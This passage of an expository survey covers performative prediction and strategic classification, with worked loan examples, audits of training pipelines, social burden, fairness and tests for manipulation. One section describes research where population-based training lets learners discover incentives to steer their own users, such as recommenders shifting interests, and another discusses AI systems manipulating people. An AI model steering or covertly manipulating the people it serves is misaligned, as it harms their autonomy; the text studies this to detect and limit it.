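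One of their examples can be worked through with a single feature, which has mean 0 and variance 1 and equals the outcome that a platform wants to predict. The platform predicts the outcome by multiplying the feature by a weight. Everyone wants a high prediction and can add up to 2 to their feature.

If the platform leads, any positive weight makes everyone add 2, so the platform chooses a low weight. If people lead, they know that the platform will retrain on whatever they present. When everyone adds μ, the platform's best weight is 1/(1 + μ²), and predictions rise by μ/(1 + μ²) on average. This increase is largest at μ = 1, so people add 1 instead of 2.

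| | Platform leads | People lead |
|---|---|---|
| Amount people add | 2 | 1 |
| Platform's weight | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Average rise in predictions | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Platform's average squared error | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Both sides do better when people lead. The example depends heavily on the platform's formula having no constant term, since with one the platform could subtract the uniform shift and make no errors. But Zrnic and colleagues also prove that neither side does worse when people lead in a logistic regression where only people with negative labels can move, so no single subtraction would undo the shift. In their simulations of this case, both sides clearly gained when people could move by 2 and at most half had positive labels. The advantage vanished when people could move by only 1, or when 90% had positive labels.

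When a platform is reactive, people can steer it. Zrnic and colleagues mention ride-hailing drivers who log off together, wait for the pricing algorithm to respond to the apparent shortage, and return once fares have risen. A response gradient that assumes drivers react to current prices would not capture this strategy. It requires coordination, because one driver logging off would hardly affect the fare.

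### How much a system can move people

A lender that few people care about cannot steer anyone, however it trains. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner measure this capacity as performative power. For a set F of classifiers that a firm could deploy,

P = max over f in F of the average over people of E[ dist(z, z_f) ],

where z is a person's current data, z_f is the data they would produce if the firm deployed f, and "dist" is any measure of distance that suits the question. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, the smallest upper limit.)

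If the distance is 1 when a person's presented score changes and 0 otherwise, P is the largest share of people whose presented scores the firm can change. For the bank at a threshold of 0, that share is 40%. Raising the threshold to 2, for example, returns applicants between −2 and 0 to their original scores and brings those between 0 and 2 up to the new threshold. If the bank could set a separate rule for each applicant, it could change everyone's presented score, and P would be 100%. Hardt and colleagues prove in general that a firm has the most power under full personalisation.

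Outside options reduce power. Acceptance is worth 2 to the bank's applicants. If they could get something worth 1.5 elsewhere, they would move by at most 0.5 for this loan, and P would fall from 40% to 10%.

Performative power, P, limits what a firm can gain from steering. If L_z is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as a person's data change, then a classifier trained on data from any past deployment has a loss in use at most 4L_zP higher than the optimal classifier's. Any two deployments produce data at most 2P apart, so a classifier's loss on the old data differs from its loss in use by at most 2L_zP. As with a wrong response model, the trained classifier's excess loss over the optimal one can be up to twice that error.

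With the distance used above and the error rate as the loss, L_z is 1. The bound on the bank's gain is then 160 percentage points, which is uninformative because an error rate can't fall by more than 100. Its actual gain over a classifier trained on its current data is just under 20 points. The bound is more useful for weak firms. A lender that can move only 1% of its applicants can gain at most 4 points from steering, and may reasonably decide not to try.

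Competition can remove a firm's performative power altogether. Hardt and colleagues consider two firms that offer identical services and must not make a loss, with applicants who go wherever acceptance is easier. Each firm undercuts the other's threshold until a lower one would lose money. If one firm then raised its threshold, its applicants would go to the rival instead of changing their features, so neither firm has any performative power. This result requires the firms' services to be perfect substitutes, and real loans seldom are.

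A market of many small firms is less extreme. If applicants choose among the firms at random and all the firms have the same loss function, the equilibrium approaches a stable classifier for the whole market as the number of firms grows. If the firms colluded, they would choose the optimal classifier instead. In the loan example, many small banks could settle anywhere between 1 and 2, while a cartel would pick 2.

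Outsiders can measure this power without seeing a firm's code. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) gave more than 80 people a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, and recorded about 57,000 searches over five months. On Google, moving the first result down one place cut its clicks by 42% on average, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the extension also put advertisements or shopping boxes on the page, the first result lost 66% of its clicks.

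Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use this result to estimate how much of a shopping-comparison site's search traffic Google could redirect. They suppose that 80% of the site's referrals from search engines come through Google, that 70% of those come while the site is among the top two results, and that the average effect is four fifths of 66%. Google could then redirect about 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or 30%, of the site's search traffic. The 80% and 70% figures are partly assumed, and the experiment concerns where people click, which takes far less effort than changing their finances. The experiment also measures how much a search engine could redirect traffic, so high power is not evidence that anyone trained the ranking to use it.

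### Selection can restore the incentive

A developer who wants to avoid steering might drop the response gradient. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether that is enough. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve a learner's performance, and hidden if the learner trains as though that incentive were absent. Ordinary gradient descent hides the incentive to change the population because each step treats the data as fixed. They were concerned that another part of the training process might reveal it.

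Population-based training, the part they studied most, trains several learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, then randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. Each learner may optimise only for immediate results, but this outer loop compares results that include the effects of the learners' earlier behaviour.

The bank could also end up steering by accident, with no response model or response gradient in its software. Suppose it has 20 branches in separate towns, with thresholds spread between 1 and 2. All of these thresholds are stable, so retraining doesn't change them. Each year, head office gives the four branches with the most errors the thresholds of the four with the fewest. The branches with thresholds nearest 2 have the fewest errors, so their thresholds gradually replace the others.

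Krueger and colleagues built two small tests. In one, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, both with a mean of zero, so zero is the most accurate prediction for each. But predicting more than 0.5 for one number removes the randomness from the other in the next round. This adds at least 0.25 to the average squared error in the current round but makes the next round easier. In the other test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. The learner is set to give future rewards no weight, so it should never cooperate.

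Learners almost always ignored the future benefit when trained by ordinary gradient methods, but often pursued it under population-based training, especially when the population was large and the intervals were short. A different outer loop, which adjusted parameters to increase the total reward over several rounds, had the same effect.

Even without an outer loop, Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last move, so it mostly cooperated in rounds that followed cooperation, when rewards were higher. It therefore credited the current action with the benefit of the previous one. A lender that compares periods of strict and lenient lending could make the same mistake if each policy lasts long enough for applicants to adapt.

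Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which showing an article raises a user's interest in similar ones, and users who like what they see come back more often. With 20 learners, population-based training became accurate faster than ordinary training and changed users' interests and the mix of users more. Accuracy alone does not explain the larger changes, because above 60% accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training at the same accuracy. Below that level, it caused less change.

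Their remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment so that none stays to benefit from its own earlier influence. Suppose two bank branches, one with a threshold of 1 and the other with a threshold of 2, swap thresholds, and head office measures errors before applicants react to the change. The threshold of 2 is now applied to people who responded to the threshold of 1, and its error is 20%. The threshold of 1 is applied to people who responded to the threshold of 2, and it makes no errors. Selection would therefore favour the lower threshold.

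Swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the normal level in both small tests, except in some cases with few learners and very short intervals, where up to 20% of moves were still cooperative. It did not work well in the news simulation. These are early results on very small systems that were built to contain the incentive. They show that removing the response gradient does not guarantee that it is absent from the whole process, but they do not show how often this happens in commercial systems.

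Work on recommenders has considered similar remedies. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) discusses making a system more short-sighted by training it over shorter periods. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that a short-sighted recommender still influences what users prefer, though less. To help detect and limit steering, it proposes learning a model of how preferences change, which is the same kind of model that makes steering possible. It uses this model to compare the preferences users would have under each candidate recommender with those they would have without one.

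### Changing people makes them harder to learn about

Steering also deprives the learner of information. At a threshold of 1.5, a fifth of the bank's applicants present exactly the same score, so the bank can no longer tell which of them started at −0.4 and which at 1.4.

*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies a more general version of this problem. An institution trains a model on a sample of people who react to it, and wants to know how the model will perform on everyone else. Ordinarily, the gap between performance on the sample and on new people shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Rodemann and colleagues prove upper bounds on this gap that also include a term for the share of the sample that reacts, so more data do not bring the bounds to zero unless that share shrinks towards zero too. Repeated retraining on the same reacting sample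 increases the bounds further, exponentially if the reactions are strong enough.

German employment records illustrate the bounds. Job centres may use predictions to decide who gets training, and the training then changes the predicted outcomes. Of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3%) changed in at least one recorded feature within 14 days. With 95% confidence, the loss on new people would exceed the loss on the sample by at most 0.30. That is a large margin, since giving every case a 50% chance would result in a loss of 0.69. Only 0.01 of the margin comes from the limited sample size, and the other 0.29 comes from the 3% who changed.

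This is a worst-case limit, not a measured loss of accuracy. It assumes that people in the sample behave as predicted and everyone else does the opposite. The records contain no real predictions from the period, so Rodemann and colleagues treated the observed changes as if a model had caused them. An institution with a well-tested response model could rule out most of the bad cases. For institutions without one, Rodemann and colleagues recommend deploying the model trained before anyone reacted and using the later samples only to estimate how many people react.

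### Testing a training pipeline

An auditor who wants to know whether a classifier owes its parameters to people's responses could close off those responses, train again, and compare the results. The procedure might go as follows:

1. List every route by which responses could influence the classifier. These include a response model in the training code, tests on live users, the choice of settings, and the choice among finished classifiers.
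2. Train a comparison classifier with all of these routes closed. The code can still simulate people's responses, but it treats the presented features as constants when it computes gradients, and any selection between candidates uses one fixed dataset at a time. Continue until the classifier is stable.
3. Measure the loss of both classifiers on the population that responds to each.
4. Repeat with other random seeds, to check that the difference is larger than the normal variation between runs.

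For the bank, the comparison would end up near 1, and the results would be as follows.

| Classifier | People have responded to 1 | People have responded to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison, threshold 1 | 10% | 0% |
| Bank's own, threshold 2 | 20% | 0% |

Because the comparison classifier is stable, no classifier of the same type does better on the population that the comparison classifier brings about. So if the bank's classifier has a lower loss in use, 0% against 10%, the improvement must come from steering. The two training runs differ only in whether people's responses could influence the parameters, so the auditor can also conclude that the bank's training arrived at its threshold because of those responses.

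The auditor should start the comparison from a classifier trained on data from before people could react, where such data exist. If the comparison starts at last year's threshold of 2, it will stay there, because 2 is also stable. The two classifiers will then be identical, and the bank will pass the test even if it originally reached 2 by steering.

So far the test relies on a response model, which may be wrong. To find out how people respond, the auditor could have the institution deploy the two classifiers in different regions long enough for people to adapt. A third region should keep the old classifier, because behaviour also changes for other reasons.

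Even then, ordinary lending records are not enough, because a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining on such partial data can mislead the learner and undermine the guarantee that it will reach a stable classifier. Partial data can also mislead an auditor. If applicants can actually move by only 1, everyone accepted at a threshold of 2 will repay, so the bank's records will show no errors even though the true error is 10%. Lending to a small random sample of rejected applicants would expose the problem.

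When live trials are impossible, the auditor can run the institution's training process on an artificial problem with a planted incentive, as Krueger and colleagues did. A process that finds the incentive there could find one in real data. If the process doesn't find it, that is weaker evidence, because the real system may offer easier ways to influence people. Neither test covers staff who use the results of past classifiers to decide what to try next. They are also an outer loop, and an auditor cannot rerun their decisions with the responses removed.

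## Gaming, improvement and who bears the cost

When a bank trains for strategic accuracy, its choice of threshold also determines which applicants will spend effort on their scores. In the loan example, the total cost to applicants is the same at thresholds of 0, 1 and 2. At each threshold, a fifth of applicants change their scores at an average cost of 1, which comes to 0.2 per applicant across the whole pool.

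| Threshold | Error after people respond | Spending by bad risks, per applicant | Spending by creditworthy people, per applicant | Average burden on a creditworthy person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.4 |

The last column averages over only creditworthy people, who are half of all applicants. If a loan is worth $10,000 to an applicant, the most accurate threshold costs the average creditworthy person $2,000, and a threshold of 0 costs them nothing.

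### The price of accuracy

Milli and colleagues named this quantity in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*. The social burden of a classifier f is the average cost that people who deserve a positive decision must pay to get one:

social burden = average, over people with y = 1, of the lowest c(x, x′) for which f accepts x′.

The definition includes costs that people would refuse to incur. At a threshold of 3, the bank's social burden is 0.9, but creditworthy people incur an average cost of only 0.4 because those with scores between 0 and 1 give up.

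Milli and colleagues' main theorem assumes that people need effort to raise their chance of a positive label but not to lower it. As the threshold rises from the best one for people who don't respond to the best one for people who do, accuracy never falls, and any gain in accuracy comes with a higher social burden. The upper threshold is the leader's solution to the Stackelberg game, so that solution has the highest burden of any threshold worth considering. Milli and colleagues argue that an institution should usually choose a threshold between these two. For example, an aid agency after a disaster has too few supplies to ignore gaming, but the people who need help most may find it very hard to change their applications.

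The theorem also shows how much social burden the response gradient adds. A bank that retrains from a threshold of 0 stops near 1, where the social burden is 0.1. A bank that follows the total gradient continues to 2, which removes the remaining 10% of errors but raises the burden to 0.4. Milli and colleagues make a similar argument for Nash equilibria, in which each side does its best given what the other is doing. In this setting, the Nash equilibria are the stable thresholds, and some of them have a lower burden than the Stackelberg solution.

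### When some people pay more than others

The burden can also fall unevenly. Milli and colleagues define the social gap as the difference in social burden between two groups, and prove that it grows with the threshold in two situations. In one, deserving members of one group tend to look less qualified. For instance, careful applicants writing in a second language can make grammatical mistakes that look like carelessness. In the other, the groups have the same features, but every change is more burdensome for one group. If each change is κ times as burdensome, the gap is κ − 1 times the other group's burden.

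They illustrate the first situation with the American credit scores from 2003. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so raising the threshold widened the gap at every cost per point they tried. The calculation uses real scores but assumed costs, so it shows the direction of the effect and not its size.

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, examine how unequal costs affect an institution's decisions about two groups. The institution knows everyone's costs but cannot use group membership. They prove that, with any threshold it could reasonably choose, the only errors it can make are accepting unqualified people from the group with lower costs and rejecting qualified people from the group with higher costs.

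Suppose the bank's applicants belong to two groups of equal size with the same spread of scores. Each unit of movement has a cost of 1 for members of group A, who will move up to 2 units, and a cost of 2 for members of group B, who will move up to 1 unit.

| Threshold | Share of group A wrongly accepted | Share of group B wrongly rejected | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
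| 2 | 0% | 10% | 5% |

The overall error is the same throughout, so the bank has no reason based on accuracy to prefer one threshold to another. But its choice determines whether a fifth of group B's creditworthy members are refused loans.

Hu and colleagues show that subsidising the disadvantaged group's costs can leave both groups worse off. Suppose the bank considers wrongful refusals slightly worse than bad loans, so it starts with a threshold of 1. It then pays half of group B's costs, which gives both groups a reach of 2, and eliminates its errors by raising its threshold to 2. But creditworthy members of both groups now spend 0.4 on average, even after the subsidy, up from 0.1 in group A and 0.2 in group B. Nobody in either group gains, and a tenth of group A lose loans that they would not have repaid.

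The subsidy costs the bank $500 per applicant on the earlier scale, so it pays for itself if each avoided error saves more than $10,000. Hu and colleagues find that in many such cases everyone, including the institution, would prefer that nobody could change their features.

### When effort changes the label

The analysis so far treats applicants who raise their scores as gaming the classifier. If they become creditworthy by doing so, the bank makes no errors at any threshold from 0 to 2, but the thresholds still have different effects.

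| Threshold | Error | Applicants who end up creditworthy | Average burden on those creditworthy at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70% | 0 |
| 1 | 0% | 60% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0% | 50% | 0.4 |

The threshold of 0 is better for applicants on both counts, but a slight doubt about improvement is enough for a bank that maximises accuracy to reject it. If one in ten of the bad risks who move is gaming, the error is 2% at a threshold of 0 and still zero at 2. The bank would therefore choose 2, and 18% of all applicants would miss the chance to become creditworthy.

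Institutions therefore need a way to encourage useful effort in particular. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models a person who divides a fixed budget of effort among several activities. The evaluator sees only features, and each feature depends on a weighted sum of the effort spent on the activities, usually with diminishing returns.

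Their main example is a student whose grade combines a test and homework. Studying improves both scores, while cheating on the test or copying homework answers improves only one. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each score, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. A teacher who graded only the test would encourage cheating. With equal weights, however, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5, so the student studies. The same is true for any weight on the test between one third and two thirds.

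This stops working when cheating and copying become too efficient. If an hour of studying added only 1 point to each score, the student could get the same result in 40 minutes by cheating for 20 and copying for 20. No grading scheme that rewards higher scores could then make studying worthwhile. Kleinberg and Raghavan generalize this by finding the least effort on other activities that would raise every feature at least as much as one unit of the desired effort. If that is less than one unit, no rule that rewards higher feature values can induce the desired effort. Otherwise, a weighted sum of the features can.

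A simple rule can therefore induce any pattern of effort that a complicated one can, and an efficient algorithm can find its weights. Combining this goal with others, such as fitting a dataset, is harder. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that the set of weights that induce the desired effort can be far from convex, which makes it difficult to search for the ones that fit best.

Their student always wants a higher score, but a loan applicant only wants to pass. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to classification and allows for more general costs and for people who may not fully know the classifier or how the features affect one another.

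Effort can be undesirable without being gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's account of a child-welfare risk tool that counts a family's use of public services, including food stamps and public housing. Eubanks argues that such a tool could lead families to avoid help they need, for fear of a high risk score.

When gaming and improvement raise the same single feature and gaming is easier, the substitution test rules out useful effort. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026) try to overcome this with repeated tests in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*. In their model, people move up or down a ladder of tests that increase in difficulty and reward. Skills carry over from one test to the next, though they fade, while gaming affects only one test.

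Suppose improvement takes twice as much effort per unit as gaming, and people keep 80% of their skill between tests. Someone who games has to raise the whole feature from scratch for every test, while someone who has built up the skill has to replace only the fifth they lost. Even at twice the effort per unit, staying at the same level through skill takes 40% as much effort as gaming. Huang and colleagues prove that a suitable sequence of thresholds can make a policy of never gaming more rewarding in the long run than a policy of never improving. This works only for people who plan ahead, because gaming is still the easiest way to pass the next test.

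### Why designing for improvement needs causal knowledge

The teacher in the grading example knows that studying produces learning and copying doesn't, but an institution with only a table of past cases may not know which responses produce real improvement. Miller and colleagues define the improvement a classifier produces as the average label after people respond minus the average label before. This is a causal effect, with exposure to the classifier as the treatment.

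Miller and colleagues prove that designing a classifier for improvement is at least as hard as discovering which variables cause which. Suppose a procedure could always find a classifier that causes improvement, or report that none exists. We could give it a cost function under which people would change only one feature. If it found a classifier, we would know that that feature affects the label. By repeating this with other cost functions, we could work out the causal structure. The result holds even if people respond only approximately optimally. They prove a similar result for constructing the kind of cost function that the theorem on social burden assumes.

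A classifier can encourage improvement even when it uses only features that have no effect on the label, so the rule of thumb of dropping such features can fail. In one example, a feature X (say, study) raises the label Y (skill), which in turn raises another feature Z (a test score). The classifier looks only at Z, which has no effect on skill. If studying makes it easier to raise the test score, people will do both. With one cost function that fits the example, they raise Z by 1 and X by 0.5, so their skill also rises by 0.5. If studying instead made test tricks harder, the same classifier would reduce skill. The effect depends on people's cost functions as well as on the causal structure, so a response model has to represent both correctly.

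### A response model that carries the label

In SERM, the response model changes each person's features but keeps the recorded label yᵢ. To account for improvement, the model must also predict what the label will become. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* gives a method for linear classifiers that uses η(x), the probability that someone with features x has a positive label. The method assumes that η stays the same when people change their features, so a person who moves from x to x′ has a positive label with probability η(x′).

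Each feature j has a weight wⱼ, which cannot be negative, and a cost αⱼ for each unit of increase. People raise only the feature with the highest ratio wⱼ/αⱼ, so if acceptance is worth β, the most they can profitably add to their score is

S(w) = β × (the largest wⱼ/αⱼ).

When labels are fixed, the best strategic classifier is the best classifier for people who don't change their features, with its threshold raised by S(w). When labels can improve, and there is a single feature with which η strictly increases, the best threshold lies somewhere between the unshifted and shifted ones.

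To train for improvement, the method first estimates η from past cases. For each person, it then works as follows:

1. Calculate the features x′ that the person will present.
2. If the person's original label was negative, estimate the probability that moving makes it positive as p = (η(x′) − η(x)) / (1 − η(x)). If it was positive, keep it.
3. Let q be the resulting probability of a positive label, which is 1 for people with positive labels and p for the others.
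4. Calculate the margin M = w·x − b + S(w), where b is the published threshold. The classifier accepts the person after they respond if M is at least 0.
5. Use the loss q × max(0, 1 − M) + (1 − q) × max(0, 1 + M).

For example, suppose a move raises η from 0.4 to 0.7. Then p = 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, so half of the negative labels become positive. With the 40% that were already positive, that makes 70%, which matches the new η. The gradient passes through both S(w) and p, so training accounts for how the classifier changes people's labels as well as their features.

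The experiments simulated people's responses and their new labels. The table compares the method with an ordinary linear classifier and with SERM.

| Dataset | Error: ordinary | Error: SERM | Error: new method | People improved: ordinary | People improved: SERM | People improved: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 62.4% | 15.5% | 15.8% | 153 | 128 | 104 |
| Home equity credit | 38.9% | 32.5% | 22.0% | 35 | 17 | 47 |
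| Law school | 5.3% | 30.1% | 4.7% | 31 | 9 | 41 |
| Census income | 40.6% | 19.5% | 6.4% | 1,330 | 725 | 2,310 |
| Synthetic | 36.6% | 21.1% | 6.3% | 148 | 35 | 192 |

The new method had the lowest error on four of the five datasets and produced the most improvement of these three methods on the same four. SERM produced less improvement than ordinary training on all five, as one would expect from a method that treats every move as gaming.

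The paper recommends the best strategic classifier as the safe choice when η is hard to estimate, because its error is never higher than that of the best classifier for people who don't move. This guarantee covers accuracy but not improvement, and in the loan example with improvement, nobody improves at the "safe" threshold of 2. The law school result also shows that a trained classifier may fall far short of the theoretical optimum.

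Assuming that η stays the same means assuming that a person who acquires the features of a typical borrower will repay like one. Miller and colleagues say nobody can avoid causal claims of this kind. The assumption may be roughly true for income or job training, but it is false for the number of books in a parent's home, and a learner that relied on it would count buying books as improvement. The experiments do not test the assumption because their simulated labels follow it.

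### Adding people's interests to the objective

An institution can limit the burden directly by adding a penalty to the training objective. Levanon and Rosenfeld proposed three such penalties, called regularisers. Training then minimises the usual strategic loss plus λR, where R is the penalty and λ sets its weight.

- Utility: R = −Σᵢ [h(Δ(xᵢ)) − c(xᵢ, Δ(xᵢ))]. This rewards decisions that people like and penalises the cost of getting them.
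- Burden: R = Σ over people with yᵢ = 1 of the lowest c(xᵢ, x′) for which f(x′) ≥ 0. This is the social burden, up to a constant factor.
- Recourse: R = Σᵢ s(−f(xᵢ)) × s(−f(Δ(xᵢ))), where s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Recourse means that a rejected person can win acceptance at a reasonable cost. A term in this sum is large when the classifier rejects someone both before and after they respond.

When the classifier is linear and the cost function is convex, finding the lowest cost of acceptance is a convex problem, so the burden penalty can use the same kind of optimisation layer as the response model.

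The choice of penalty strongly affects where the bank sets its threshold. If the bank minimises its error rate plus λ times the average burden, it keeps its threshold at 2 until λ reaches 0.25. Beyond that, the best threshold is 1/(2λ), so it falls gradually towards 0. With the utility penalty, averaged over all applicants, the best threshold stays at 2 until λ is about 0.42 and then drops straight to −5, where the bank lends to everyone. This happens because the utility penalty gives the same value to a loan to a bad risk as to a loan to anyone else.

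Levanon and Rosenfeld trained classifiers with different values of λ on the credit-card default data and simulated people's responses. For all three penalties, a small λ improved the social measure considerably with little or no loss of accuracy.

This is consistent with the theorem that more accuracy always means more burden, because the theorem sets no size for the increase. At a smooth optimum, the total gradient is zero, so lowering the threshold slightly barely reduces accuracy, while the burden falls at a steady rate. Suppose an applicant's chance of repaying rises evenly from 0 at a score of −5 to 1 at a score of 5, and moving doesn't change that chance. The best threshold is still 2.

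| Threshold | Error after people respond | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.0% | 1.14 |
| 1.5 | 25.25% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 26.0% | 0.72 |
| 0 | 29.0% | 0.42 |

Giving up a quarter of a percentage point of accuracy reduces the burden by a fifth. In the original loan example, the error has a sharp minimum at a threshold of 2 instead of a smooth one, so the same change of threshold would raise the error by 5 percentage points. Real data usually contain enough uncertainty about who will repay to resemble the smooth version.

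An institution can also limit how much more it encourages some groups to improve than others. *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata, 2025) describes a framework in which an outside party, such as a regulator, specifies which features are worth improving and how to measure differences between groups. The institution then chooses how large a difference to allow and picks the best rule within that limit. Changing features may be harder for some groups than others, and people learn about the rule only from others in their own group. In tests on census income data split by age, country and education, the limit worsened the institution's results most when the groups already differed in the features the outside party wanted people to improve.

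### Whether to start from accuracy at all

Penalties of this kind leave accuracy as the main goal and treat welfare as a correction. In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025), Rosenfeld and Xu argue that this is the wrong starting point, because accuracy is itself a welfare measure that values every correct prediction equally. Since no classifier is right about everyone, correct predictions are scarce, and the choice of classifier determines who gets them. They propose choosing the classifier that produces the largest social gain, and including a model of people's responses when calculating that gain.

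Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions*, turn the idea into a training method. Each person gains vᵢ from a correct prediction, and the learner minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ × [1 if the prediction for person i is wrong, 0 otherwise].

Suppose one classifier is right about nine people who each gain 1, and another is right only about a tenth person, who gains 100. A designer who maximises accuracy would choose the first, for a total gain of 9 instead of 100. Sadi and colleagues prove that the loss of welfare can be arbitrarily large.

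Only the people know these values, and everyone has a reason to exaggerate. Sadi and colleagues therefore hold an auction among the people in the training data, with payments that make truthful reporting each person's best strategy. For several common linear methods, the number of people who pay anything stays below a fixed limit regardless of the dataset's size, and nobody pays after training.

This approach suits medical diagnosis or career advice, where people want the truth. It does not transfer directly to lending, because an applicant who is a bad risk gains nothing from an accurate refusal. A welfare objective for the bank would need a separate value for each kind of decision, and someone would have to decide how much to count a loan to a person who will default. If nobody makes that decision carefully, the classifier can end up lending to everyone, as it does under the utility penalty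 once λ is large enough.

Accuracy has a more serious problem when the classifier influences whether people deserve a positive decision. In *Classification in Equilibrium*, Penn and Patty (2025) study people who choose whether to comply with a standard, such as paying their taxes. The cost of complying differs from person to person. The institution that classifies them sees only a noisy signal, which tends to be higher for people who comply, and it publishes its classification rule in advance.

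In one of their examples, the reward is worth 4, the cost of compliance averages 0.5, and 16% of people would comply without any incentive. The table compares the most accurate rule that rewards high signals with the most accurate rule that rewards low ones.

| | Rewards signals above −0.26 | Rewards signals below −1.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 87% |
| People who comply | 91% | 7% |

The second rule is more accurate because it discourages compliance. It rewards only about 6% of people, and hardly anyone complies, so refusing nearly everybody is nearly always correct. An institution that maximised accuracy would give up 84 percentage points of compliance to gain 2 points of accuracy. This is a clear case of steering, because the rule makes people easier to predict by making them less likely to comply.

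Penn and Patty built the example to show that this can happen, so it is not evidence of how common such cases are. The linear method for endogenous improvement could not produce this rule, because it does not allow negative weights. But a rule that refused everyone in the example would be 84% accurate, so even a learner restricted to sensible-looking rules would gain only about 1 point of accuracy from encouraging people to comply.

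They also identify objectives that rule out this outcome. Whichever decision the institution makes, it must be at least as satisfied if the person complied as if they did not, and it must not prefer the wrong decision for both compliers and non-compliers. Accuracy fails the first condition because refusing someone counts as correct only if that person did not comply, so the institution does better when fewer of the people it refuses have complied. An objective that gives a reward only when the person is sufficiently likely to have complied meets both conditions, because it gives no reward for correct refusals.

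If people can also cheat, by improving their signal with less effort than compliance takes, the most accurate rule may have two cutoffs and reward either only people whose signals fall between them or only people whose signals fall outside them. Such a rule can discourage cheating and make signals easier to interpret. It can also increase or reduce compliance, and an institution that judges its classifier by accuracy alone would not learn which had happened.

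## Incentive design or manipulation

A bank that chooses its threshold for its effect on applicants is influencing them on purpose, as is a teacher who announces what the exam will cover, or a con artist. Philosophers, computer scientists and legislators have proposed tests to separate acceptable influence from manipulation, and these tests give different answers about classifiers trained through a response model.

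### Four tests

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. In one of their examples, a car dealership manager wants her staff to work late in summer. She can argue that late shoppers mean more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion, because the staff can see what she is doing and can refuse. If she threatens to fire anyone who goes home, she is coercing them, because she has removed every acceptable alternative, though they still understand their situation. If she is bluffing and has no power to fire anyone, she is manipulating them.

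Manipulators often exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions, and they can do more damage by targeting a particular person's weaknesses. But Susser and colleagues treat only being hidden as essential to manipulation. Even influence that benefits its target can be manipulative, because it takes away some of the person's authorship of their own decisions.

An influence can be open even if people do not know every detail. Smokers who see a graphic warning on a cigarette packet can guess roughly why it is there. If they later learned that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to put it there so that smokers would drink instead, they would rightly feel manipulated. Influence is hidden when it violates assumptions that people can normally rely on.

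Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe four properties that a definition of manipulation might use:

- Incentive: influencing people increases the system's reward or lowers its loss during training.
- Intent: we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This does not require a mind.
- Covertness: people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
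- Harm: on one account, people would have been better off if the system had not acted.

Carroll and colleagues do not settle on a definition of manipulation, but they think it probably has to be covert. They also warn that systems which model people's responses to a classifier "may end up manipulating the population". The side effect they cite, greater inequality, is evidence of harm but not of covertness.

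In *Ethics and Incentives*, the political theorist Ruth Grant (2006) observes that an incentive looks inherently ethical when seen as a form of trade, because both sides agree to it, but needs more justification when seen as a form of power, a way of getting people to do what someone else wants. She therefore judges incentives in general by their purpose, by whether people respond voluntarily, and by their effect on the character of those involved, so an incentive can fail her test even if it isn't hidden. Times Higher Education's review of her later book, *Strings Attached*, quotes her underlying principle that power is legitimate only when it treats everyone with dignity, as "beings capable of moral agency".

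The legal test comes from Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current wording. Point (a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" under these conditions:

- The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially.
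- The system does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- They make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The result causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Point (b) prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". Like point (a), it requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but it does not require an impaired ability to make an informed decision. The July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added prohibitions on sexual imagery to Article 5 and left points (a) and (b) unchanged.

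### The argument from prices and exams

The argument for calling this kind of training incentive design depends on the rule being public. An applicant who knows that the threshold is 2 can work out whether reaching it is worthwhile, and Susser and colleagues count open, resistible incentives as persuasion.
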